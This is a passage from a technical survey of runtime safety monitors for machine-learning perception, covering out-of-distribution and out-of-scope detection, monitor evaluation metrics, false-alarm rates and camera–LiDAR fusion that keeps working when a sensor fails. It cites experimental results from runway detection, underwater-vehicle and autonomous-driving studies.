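| The aircraft banks at 12° when the limit is 10°. The picture looks ordinary, and the network finds the runway. | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| A wrong exposure setting makes the picture far too bright on a normal approach. The network still finds the runway. | Accept | Reject | Accept |
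| On a normal approach, in an ordinary picture, the network marks a taxiway instead of the runway. | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Engineers can write an ODD monitor as a list of rules, but it usually needs readings from other sensors, such as the aircraft's position and bank angle. A dirty lens changes none of those readings, so the monitor cannot detect it.

For OMS, there is an exact definition. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

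D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. A deployed device has no access to Ω(x), so its monitor can only estimate whether x is in scope. The scope is specific to each model and changes when the model is retrained.

There is no clear boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% respectively. The factor at which the photographs count as OOD is the designer's choice.

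Researchers also disagree on the terms. Dario and colleagues classify any monitor that reads the network's internal values or outputs as an OMS monitor, including many whose inventors presented them as OOD detectors. Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and OMS as two ways of evaluating the same monitor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an input is out of scope if it fails to activate the internal features that the network's output normally relies on.

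### Scores for a single input

Most monitors reduce an input to one number and reject it when the number passes a threshold. The cheapest uses the network's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier computes a number zᵢ, the logit, for each class i, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest pᵢ is the softmax confidence. It is a weak safeguard because networks can be wrong with 100% confidence, as *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

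The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax discards:

E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 97.6% and an energy of −6.0. If a fault lowers every logit by 5, to 1, −3 and −4, the confidence is still 97.6%, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy rises to −1.0, which shows that the network responds more weakly to all three classes.

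Other scores look further inside the network. Let v be the list of values, or features, in one of its later layers, μ_c their average over the training examples of class c, and S their covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

d² = min_c (v − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

A Kalman filter's residual test uses the same calculation, with residuals in place of features. With 64 features and ten classes, a device must store 640 averages and 2,080 distinct matrix entries, or about 11 kilobytes at four bytes each. With 1,280 features, the matrix alone takes 3.3 megabytes, far more memory than a microcontroller has. Storing only the variances solves the memory problem, but the monitor then misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

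A box monitor stores the lowest and highest values of each feature in training and rejects an input if any feature lies outside its range. Guérin and colleagues advise building the box without the training examples that the network misclassifies, since these tend to be outliers that widen it. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training pictures. Across their tests, leaving such pictures out raised the average share of errors detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no extra false alarms. An int8 network's internal values saturate at the ends of their 8-bit ranges, so a box that spans the full range never rejects anything.

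An autoencoder is a second network, trained to compress each training picture and then reconstruct it. If x̂ is its reconstruction of a picture x with n pixel values, the reconstruction error is

e = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

A row of dead pixels is unlike anything in the training pictures, so the autoencoder will probably reconstruct it badly and e will be large. Blur can make e smaller, because a picture without fine detail is easier to reconstruct.

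None of these scores can detect a frozen camera if its last picture was an ordinary one.

### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) describes how to monitor a classifier by comparing a batch of recent inputs with the training data, instead of checking each input separately. The developer first stores the distribution of each feature for each class. In operation, the device collects inputs in a buffer, groups them by predicted class and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones. The system keeps using the model if the distance is small, and switches to an alternative or alerts a person if it is large.

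One of the distances is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max_x |F_train(x) − F_recent(x)|

F(x) is the share of values at or below x. Suppose a sensor's readings are normally distributed and a fault adds an offset of one standard deviation. At the midpoint between the old and new averages, F_train is 69% and F_recent is 31%, so D is 0.38. Noise that doubles the standard deviation gives a D of only 0.16. With a large training set and a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm limit is about 1.36/√n for n recent readings, using the constant from *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). The device therefore needs roughly 13 independent readings to detect the offset and about 70 to detect the noise.

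Another option is the Wasserstein distance. For a single feature, it is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |F_train(x) − F_recent(x)| dx

An offset of 3 °C gives a W of exactly 3 °C, whereas D never exceeds 1, however large the offset. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies W separately to the red, green and blue values of traffic-sign pictures. It uses bootstrapping (repeated random resampling) to estimate how often sound data would produce a distance at least as large. By its formula, the monitor rejects a picture if this probability is 1% or less for any colour. Together, the three tests can produce false alarms on up to 3% of sound pictures.

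Both distances ignore the order of the readings, so the monitor misses intermittent freezing and rotated pictures, which leave the distribution of values almost unchanged. A sensor that stays stuck at one value still gives a D of at least 0.5.

The size of the buffer determines the delay. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) calculated that 91 frames were needed for a model that classified a simulated car's driving style, and added a margin to reach 120. At 30 frames a second, that takes four seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 120 metres. A fault that lasts half a second affects only an eighth of the buffer.

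Misclassified examples lay further from the training data. For a nearest-neighbour model, D averaged 0.083 for wrong answers and 0.019 for right ones. However, Farhad and colleagues tested the alarm on easy cases, where it had to distinguish batches in which the model got every frame wrong from batches in which it got at least 80% right. The balance between correct and false alarms was far worse for the most reckless driving style than for a moderate one. The SafeML documentation gives no universally safe buffer size or threshold.

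The table compares the scores. Its entries on faults are based mainly on how each score works, so a designer still has to test them on the actual device.

| Score | Extra storage | Tends to detect | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | One threshold | Noise or blur that leaves two classes almost equally likely | A fault that makes one class look like another, such as a gain of 0.5 that makes a worn bearing look sound |
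| Energy | One threshold | A weak response to every class | The same faults as softmax |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11 KB for 64 features and ten classes | Unusual patterns, such as strong noise | Small offsets, and any fault that hardly changes the chosen layer |
| Autoencoder error | A second network and a reconstructed picture (225 KB for 320 × 240 pixels in colour) | Dead pixels, stripes, sharp-edged dirt | Blur |
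| Distribution distances | A summary of the training data and a buffer (480 bytes per feature for 120 readings) | Lasting offsets, gain changes, added noise, stuck values | Brief faults, rotation, intermittent freezing |

### Does unfamiliar mean wrong?

All the scores except softmax confidence measure how unusual an input is. Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting unusual inputs is a poor substitute for detecting errors. At the error rates they report, the network would get 63 of 1,000 original photographs wrong, and 196 of 1,000 photographs brightened by a factor of 2. A perfect OOD monitor that rejects every brightened photograph would catch 196 of the 259 errors, but it would miss the other 63 and discard 804 correct answers.

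They repeated the comparison in 54 scenarios, combining three collections of pictures, two networks and nine kinds of unfamiliar input. A perfect OOD monitor usually missed many of the network's errors. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed objects from unknown classes, so every answer to them was wrong, it missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. It missed more with brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures. Real monitors also ranked differently depending on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar inputs or errors, so the winner of an OOD benchmark may not be the best choice for a product.

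In robotics, how well unfamiliarity predicts failure depends on the task. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) compared a Mahalanobis score, which measures how unfamiliar an input is, with a small network trained to predict a robot's failures. The comparison was based on how often each method scored a failed run higher than a successful run of the same task, where guessing gives 50%. On one set of simulated tasks, the Mahalanobis score reached 80.5% and the network 69.8%. On another set, the Mahalanobis score reached 66.3% and the network 70.7%.

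A monitor that misses most errors can still be worth having if it catches the dangerous ones. The four researchers who raised the objection also make this case, in a paper by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Suppose a car's network overlooks 100 pedestrians, 98 of them on the pavement and two in the road. A monitor that catches only the two has detected 2% of the errors but removed most of the danger. They therefore judge a monitor by its effect on the whole system, using three measures:

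Safety Gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)

Residual Hazard = average of (S with a perfect model − S with the monitor)

Availability Cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

S measures how safe the events after a prediction are, and M measures how well the system progresses with its task. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard always add up to the hazard that the unmonitored model causes. Safety Gain can be negative, for example if false alarms make a car brake hard in fast traffic.

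These measures answer the objection only if someone can calculate S and M. For most real systems, nobody can work out every consequence of a single prediction, so Guerin and colleagues allow approximations based on labelled test data. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes researchers who instead use a simulator to run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

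### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used simplified versions of these measures to test an ODD, an OOD and an OMS monitor together. They used only the synthetic images from LARD, a public dataset for runway detection, which were made with Google Earth Studio. Of the 12,212 training images, they kept the 7,868 (64%) that showed an approach within the stated operating conditions.

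They then divided the pictures by runway, because pictures of one runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of the training pictures into the validation set. The split left 6,410 pictures of 22 runways for training and 1,458 pictures of five others for validation. The network was YOLOv5-n, a small object detector suited to real-time use. It had to draw a box around the runway, and a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together.

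The monitors were simple:

- The ODD monitor used the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. It accepted a picture taken 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, at a path angle of 2.2° to 3.8° below the horizontal and within 4° to either side, if roll, pitch and yaw were also within limits. The stated conditions included clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather records, so the monitor could not check it.
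- The OOD monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected the picture if any of the four was extreme by the standards of the training set.
- The OMS monitor was a box monitor. It compared the network's last internal values for each detection with those from correct detections in training.

The first test used 2,212 pictures of 79 new runways. Safety Gain here is the share of all pictures that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual Hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted, and Availability Cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how many of the rejected pictures the network got wrong.

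| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Errors among rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

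Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the network's errors but also rejected 39% of the pictures it got right. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the pictures that all three accepted, compared with 20.2% of all pictures.

The combined monitors gained 9.7 percentage points, while their separate gains add up to 12.7. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because the combined gain nearly matches the sum. But if each monitor had caught errors independently of the others, the combined gain would have been about 10.2 points, so the errors they caught differed no more than chance would produce.

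The last column supports the objection to unfamiliarity. The network made an error on one picture in five, so a monitor that rejected pictures at random would have been right in 20% of its rejections. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better. The OMS monitor, which used the network's own response, was right almost twice as often as chance. The ODD monitor is meant to enforce the stated conditions, however, so it is correct to reject a picture outside them even if the network finds the runway.

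For the second test, the researchers corrupted every test picture in five ways at three levels of severity, which produced 33,180 pictures. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The next table shows the results for the mildest and most severe levels as shares of all pictures.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Errors the OOD monitor rejected | Correct results the OOD monitor rejected | Errors the OMS monitor rejected | Correct results the OMS monitor rejected |
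|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Brightness, severe | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Defocus, mild | 24.6% | 7.3% | 26.7% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Defocus, severe | 61.6% | 61.6% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, mild | 27.2% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 4.9% | 9.2% |
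| Frosted blur, severe | 40.7% | 28.4% | 43.3% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, severe | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor let no errors through under severe brightness, defocus or noise because it rejected every picture, which is the right response for a camera in that state. Rejection is less clearly right for severe fog, where the monitor rejected 95% of the pictures although the network had handled 71% of them correctly. Dario and colleagues consider losing these correct outputs acceptable because such corruptions are rare.

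Under medium frosted blur, the network's error rate rose to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejected only 19.4% of the pictures, about the same share as without corruption. The blur evidently left all four measured properties within their usual ranges.

The OMS monitor did badly on noise. At the severe level, it caught 4.7 of the 81.6 points of error, fewer than random rejection at the same rate would have. This is possibly because it examines only the runways that the network detects, so it may have nothing to examine when the network misses a runway. Adding it to the OOD monitor helped most where the OOD monitor was weak. With mild frosted blur, for instance, the addition raised the share of errors caught from about 19% to 33%.

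The corruptions came from software rather than damaged cameras, and more elaborate monitors might do better. Dario and colleagues judge the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

### A fault detector with its own monitor

A fault detector that uses machine learning can itself receive inputs it cannot handle. In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021) built such a detector for a simulated underwater vehicle, the BlueROV2, and added a monitor to supervise it. The faults were in the vehicle's six thrusters, not its sensors, but the same arrangement could supervise a sensor-fault detector.

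Once a second, a small network reads the six thruster commands, the six measured speeds and the commanded change of heading. It sorts the situation into one of 22 classes, which indicate whether a thruster is faulty, which one, and how much power it has lost. The monitor's own network, with about 12,300 weights, then maps the same 13 numbers to a point in a space where examples of one class lie close together. For each class, the monitor calculates

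α = (distance to the centre of that class) / (distance to the nearest other centre)

A small α means the input is typical of the class. To decide what counts as small, the monitor uses conformal prediction, which compares each new α with the values for a set of calibration examples. The p-value for the class is the share of calibration examples with an α at least as large. Credibility is the p-value of the class the detector chose, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value of any other class.

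Suppose the point is 2 units from the centre of the chosen class and 8 from the nearest other centre, so α is 0.25. If 30% of the calibration examples have an α of 0.25 or more, the credibility is 0.30. If no other class has a p-value above 0.01, the confidence is 0.99. The monitor combines them as 0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence, which gives −0.03, and accepts the output because the result is above its threshold of −0.1. With a credibility of 0.05, the result would be −0.25 and the monitor would reject the output. The researchers chose the two weights by trying many combinations on test runs. The negative weight on confidence is odd, since high confidence is supposed to be a good sign, and that weight may not suit other data.

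In missions with sharper turns than the training runs, 84% of the detector's outputs were correct. Based on the published figures, of every 1,000 outputs, the monitor would reject about 112 of the 160 wrong ones and only 14 of the 840 correct ones. A softmax threshold of 0.99 rejected nearly all the wrong outputs but also about 660 of the correct ones. A lower threshold would have made the comparison fairer.

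This ratio is much better than in the runway test, where the three monitors rejected three correct pictures for every error. The task was easier because the input was 13 numbers instead of a picture, and the simulated faults were of the same kinds as in training. The researchers also shuffled individual seconds of data before setting some aside for calibration, so the calibration set probably contained near-copies of training examples. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing their pictures by runway.

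When the monitor rejects an output, the vehicle continues as if all its thrusters were working. This avoids needless intervention, but if the rejected output was a correct fault report, the fault goes uncorrected for at least another second. Without the detector, thruster faults kept the vehicle from finishing 27 of 60 missions. With the detector and its monitor, the vehicle could rebalance its thrusters, and the results by fault type suggest that only six missions failed.

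Monitors can also go out of date. Jadhav and colleagues tested a failure predictor on recorded runs of real robot arms, first on one task and then on another with a differently trained model. After the switch, the predictor's score fell from 62% to 54%, close to guessing. Refitting its last layer after each run raised the score to 66%. The update needs little computing power, as the whole monitor took about 2 milliseconds per decision on one processor core of a small robotics computer and stored 1 megabyte of data. But it requires a record of whether each run succeeded, which most embedded devices don't have.

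### Why most alarms are false

In these experiments, between a sixth and a fifth of the outputs were wrong even on uncorrupted data. Faults are much rarer in a working product, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is faulty, and a monitor detects 95% of faulty frames but also raises an alarm on 5% of sound ones. In a million frames, 100 are faulty, and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises 49,995 false alarms on the other 999,900. Only 95 of 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

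P(fault | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

At 30 frames a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two-thirds of a second. A driver would soon ignore the alarms, and a car that braked at each one would be undrivable.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to require several alarms in a row. Suppose that faults last at least five frames, that one stretch of frames in 10,000 is faulty, and that the monitor's mistakes on different frames are independent. If the monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each normal frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

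| Alarms required in a row | Faulty stretches detected | Sound stretches with a false alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.25% | 3% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.0125% | 41% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.00003% | 99.6% |

The detection rates are for a single stretch, and a longer fault gives the monitor more chances.

Consecutive frames are not independent, though. At 30 frames a second, whatever triggers a false alarm, such as a strange shadow or an unusual road surface, is usually still in view in the next frame. If a false alarm on one frame has a 90% chance of recurring on the next, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%. Only about 0.2% of alarms are then correct, the same as with a single frame, and requiring five in a row hardly helps. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, has the same weakness when readings are correlated.

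Frames further apart provide more independent evidence. If false alarms still occur on 5% of frames and have a 90% chance of recurring on the next frame, the chance of another one second later is only 8%. If a warning required alarms on three frames, each a second apart, about 20% of warnings would be correct, as long as the fault lasts that long. This check takes two seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 60 metres. The underwater vehicle can wait longer, and it surfaces because of a weak vertical thruster only if the warning persists.

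## Models that keep working when one of several sensors fails

If a monitor takes two seconds to confirm a fault, the model receives faulty input during that time. In a system with several sensors, designers can also build the model to keep working when one fails. Most research on this concerns detectors that use a car's cameras and LiDAR to locate vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in three dimensions. These networks are far too large for a microcontroller, but the same principles apply to a small device with two sensors.

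### Where a model combines its sensors

A designer can combine the raw data, the features that a network extracts from them, or the final decisions.

Software that combines raw sensor data might find the camera pixel that corresponds to each LiDAR point and attach the pixel's colour or class to the point. If a knock turns the camera slightly, a point on a distant pedestrian may get the colour or class of a wall to one side. If the LiDAR stops, there are no points, so the model has no input.

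In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, and later layers process the networks' outputs together. BEVFusion, a widely used design, converts camera and LiDAR features to a shared overhead map of the surroundings. Its later layers were trained on examples in which both sensors worked, so faulty features from one sensor can spoil the result even when the other sensor is sound. Paek and Kong (2025) call such designs deeply coupled in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, and add that changing the number of sensors requires retraining the whole network.

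When a system combines final decisions, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule merges their lists of detected objects. A fault in one sensor then affects only that sensor's list, but the rule has to choose when the lists disagree. The system also loses weak evidence, since a pedestrian who is faint in both the camera image and the LiDAR data may appear in neither list.

### A confident faulty sensor

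The standard rule for merging two independent measurements weights each by the inverse of its variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the car ahead is 50 m away. The camera reports 50 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, while a faulty LiDAR reports 60 m with a stated standard deviation of 0.5 m. If each reading is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the camera's weight is 1/4 = 0.25 and the LiDAR's is 1/0.25 = 4. The faulty LiDAR therefore has 94% of the total weight, and the combined estimate is (0.25 × 50 + 4 × 60)/4.25 = 59.4 m.

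The formula also gives the result a standard deviation of 1/√4.25, or about 0.49 m. This figure does not depend on the readings, so it would be the same if the two sensors differed by only 10 cm. A planner that receives only the combined estimate therefore cannot detect the conflict.

If the LiDAR had stopped altogether, the system would have used the camera's correct 50 m. If the LiDAR's stated standard deviation had risen to 10 m, in line with its real error, the system would have estimated 50.4 m. The damage therefore depends on whether the system has information about the fault. A loss is announced when the stream stops and silent when it continues with wrong data.

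### When the stream stops

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, compared how well detectors perform after an announced sensor loss. On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, they replaced all camera images with black ones or removed all LiDAR points. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed objects and false detections.

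| Detector | Both sensors | No camera pictures | No LiDAR points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.6 | 42.5 |

TransFusion looks for candidate objects in the LiDAR data first, so it finds nothing without that data. The last three detectors were designed with missing sensors in mind, and MoME is Park and colleagues' own detector. When the LiDAR lost only part of its view and still covered the 120° in front of the car, BEVFusion scored 22.0 and MoME scored 50.6.

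The usual remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) retrained BEVFusion's later layers on three versions of every example: both sensors, LiDAR only and cameras only. They also replaced its fusion step with a simple average. These changes raised its mAP from 56.4 to 64.5 without cameras and from 1.1 to 20.0 without LiDAR, though the latter is still well below UniBEV's score. The *MambaFusion* (2026) detector, trained with a 15% chance of sensor removal, kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR, compared with 89% and 60% for MoME. Even these recent detectors lose about a third or more of their score when the LiDAR fails.

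Both sensors can also stop at once. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) removed each sensor's input independently from 30% of frames, so both were missing in about 9%. CMT's mAP fell from 70.1 to 42.9. An add-on that predicts the missing features from the previous six frames raised it to 58.8. The add-on suits short interruptions because each prediction is used to make the next, so errors accumulate.

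### When the stream continues but is wrong

In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Zoox tested a detector that combines cameras, LiDAR and radar. They tested the same model with a silent fault, in which camera images arrived 100 ms late, and with an announced loss of all camera data. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, which balance missed objects against false detections.

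| Training | Camera in the test | Cyclists | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | On time | 32.1 | 52.8 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary | 100 ms late | 14.1 | 36.6 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary | Removed | 30.9 | 52.9 | 30.1 |
| With delays | On time | 30.8 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| With delays | 100 ms late | 32.1 | 52.1 | 26.8 |

With ordinary training, the model performed far worse with late camera images than with none. Movement between the camera image and the LiDAR or radar measurements can hardly explain the result for pedestrians, who walk about 14 cm in 100 ms, and the software already corrects for the car's own motion. The model also receives the time difference between each LiDAR or radar point and the image, and ordinary training never included such large differences. This unfamiliar input may partly explain the poor performance.

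Adding about one delayed example for every 80 ordinary ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. With one for every five, accuracy fell on both delayed and on-time data. Fan and colleagues recommend using late data up to a set limit, such as 150 ms, and discarding anything later. Discarding LiDAR data reduces accuracy much more than discarding images.

Misalignment is another silent fault. Essl and colleagues tested it with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. These are the results for the most severe level:

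| Detector | Both sound | Misaligned | LiDAR alone | Camera alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 70.3 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 10.7 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 69.7 | 44.1 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| UniBEV | 68.5 | 44.9 | 65.3 | 42.4 |

All three detectors did worse with misaligned sensors than with a correctly aligned LiDAR alone, so the system should ignore the camera if the camera has moved. Ignoring a LiDAR that has moved would make detection even worse, because only the camera would be left. The system therefore needs to know which sensor has moved, and it cannot tell that from the misalignment alone.

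In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) simulated LiDAR crosstalk, which adds false points of the kind that another LiDAR's pulses can cause. It cut MoME's mAP from 71.2 to 10.8, well below the 42.4 MoME scored with no LiDAR. Published scores for three other detectors under crosstalk are between 67 and 69. Those scores are averages over five levels of severity, while MoME's is for one level, but this difference is unlikely to account for such a large gap. Evidently, a detector that handles missing sensors unusually well can still fail on a silent fault that others tolerate. Random noise on the LiDAR points barely affected MoME, and Thai and colleagues do not explain why crosstalk lowered its score so much.

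Mistimed data sometimes cause less harm. A different detector with the same name, in *MambaFusion* (2025), was given camera and LiDAR data whose timestamps no longer matched, in a test called "stuck". Its mAP fell from 72.7 to 71.3, compared with 70.6 when the front camera was missing. In the "stuck" test, the older detector MVX-Net fell from 61.0 to 43.8.

### Learning which sensor to trust

A model can learn to give a poor signal less weight. ModalPatch includes a small network that estimates the variance σ² of each predicted feature. Apart from a constant, its training minimizes

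½ (e²/σ² + ln σ²)

where e is the actual error. In the distance example, an error of 10 m with a σ of 0.5 m gives a penalty of 199, whereas a σ of 10 m gives 2.8. Training therefore strongly discourages false confidence. However, calculating e requires the correct value, which is available only in training, and the network may still estimate a small σ for a fault unlike any it has seen.

*RAF* (2026) applies a similar idea to cameras with snow or rain on the lens. It trains a network directly to rate how reliable each pixel is. Earlier designs learned these ratings only indirectly, from the detector's overall error.

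Another approach gives each sensor its own branch. MoME has three decoders, the parts of the network that turn features into detected objects. One uses camera features, one LiDAR features and one both. A router sends each candidate object to one of them. When Park and colleagues ran all three and kept the most confident answer, mAP with working sensors fell to 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single decoder, because the decoders' confidence scores were not comparable. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) found a similar drop in *SARFusion*, from 70.7 to 52.4, when they used three branches without a router. With a router that also uses weather and lighting, the score was 71.1.

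MoME's router responds much more to missing data than to degraded data. It sent 92% of candidates to the camera decoder when the LiDAR was missing, and all of them to the LiDAR decoder when the cameras were missing. With simulated mud on the cameras, 81% still went to the combined decoder. In simulated fog, 99% did, compared with 94% on clean data. Park and colleagues had trained the router only on complete removal of a sensor's data.

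Thai and colleagues leave an existing detector unchanged and add small networks, trained on simulated faults, that correct each sensor's features before the detector combines them. In simulated snow, the networks raised one detector's score for cars from 34.6 to 54.7. On MoME, they raised the score under crosstalk only from 10.8 to 16.3, and they did not help when the LiDAR was missing because there was nothing to correct. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, instead place a correcting module after the fusion step and report a gain of 4.4% mAP in low light.

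When every sensor works, these methods cost little accuracy:

| Method | Accuracy with sound sensors | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor removal (SB-BEVFusion) | mAP 66.9 → 67.4, NDS 70.3 → 69.7 | Three versions of each training example |
| Training on delays (Zoox) | F1 32.1 → 30.8 for cyclists, 52.8 → 52.4 for cars, 28.2 → 28.5 for pedestrians | A realistic range of delays to imitate |
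| Prediction with variance-based weights (ModalPatch) | Unchanged, because the detector uses the real features when none are missing | Stored features from six frames |
| Separate branches (MoME) | mAP 70.3 → 71.2 | 274 ms per frame instead of 270 |
| Feature correction (on MoME) | mAP 71.2 → 70.7 | 260 ms per frame instead of 255 |

The added time is small, but 270 ms per frame is already too slow for a camera that delivers ten frames a second.

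### Faults on a real road

All these scores come from recorded data. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) corrupted the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. The street has curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly block the lane. They tested a network that steers from camera images alone and a system that detects obstacles with LiDAR alone and plans a path around them. Neither combines the two sensors, so the results show how a fault affects driving when no other sensor can compensate.

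Fifty-six of the 72 kinds of simulated fault ran fast enough for the road tests. The researchers started each at its highest severity and lowered it after every failure.

| Result | Camera faults | LiDAR faults |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the route at the most severe level | 21 | 4 |
| Completed it only at a milder level | 15 | 10 |
| Failed at every level | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 20 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the camera faults had five levels and the LiDAR faults three, and the two systems work differently.

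The camera system failed in many ways. Simulated snowflakes made the steering swing so much that most runs could not begin. False colours led to collisions after 13–57% of the route. Sun glare made the car turn too little and leave its path about halfway along, while heavy JPEG compression made it turn too sharply. The LiDAR system's failures were mostly collisions. Two levels of Gaussian noise ended runs after 13% and 24% of the route, and uniform noise ended one after 10%.

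Tests on recordings predicted these failures poorly. For the camera system, none of the five combinations of fault and severity that changed the steering most on recordings was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road. Impulse noise left 96% of the LiDAR detections intact on recordings, but the car failed at every level of that noise. During the drives, other vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's detections. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even a brief gap can cause a collision.

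An average detection score also does not show which errors are dangerous. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection and gave the car's planner false information in about half of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, angular drift and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds.

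### From simulated faults to real ones

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested whether training on simulated faults helps against real disturbances. They retrained the camera network on its original training images plus a corrupted copy of each. The original and retrained networks each drove the street three times in each of four real conditions: mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed only one. In normal conditions, both completed every run, and the retrained network strayed 14% less from the reference path.

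This is strong evidence that training with crude simulated faults can help, but it comes from one car on one street that the training data also covered. The simulated faults included rain, raindrops and glare, so the real conditions were not entirely new to the model, and none of the tests involved a broken sensor.

There is less evidence for models that combine sensors. The standard collections of corrupted driving data, published in 2023 and 2024, contain simulated faults. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many bad-weather tests use the types of weather found in the training data, so they reveal little about unfamiliar conditions. An advantage on simulated faults can also shrink on real recordings. On night scenes, MoME scored 43.0, about the same as BEVFusion (42.8) and below another detector, GraphBEV (45.1). Its lead over BEVFusion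 was larger in real rain, at 72.2 to 69.9.

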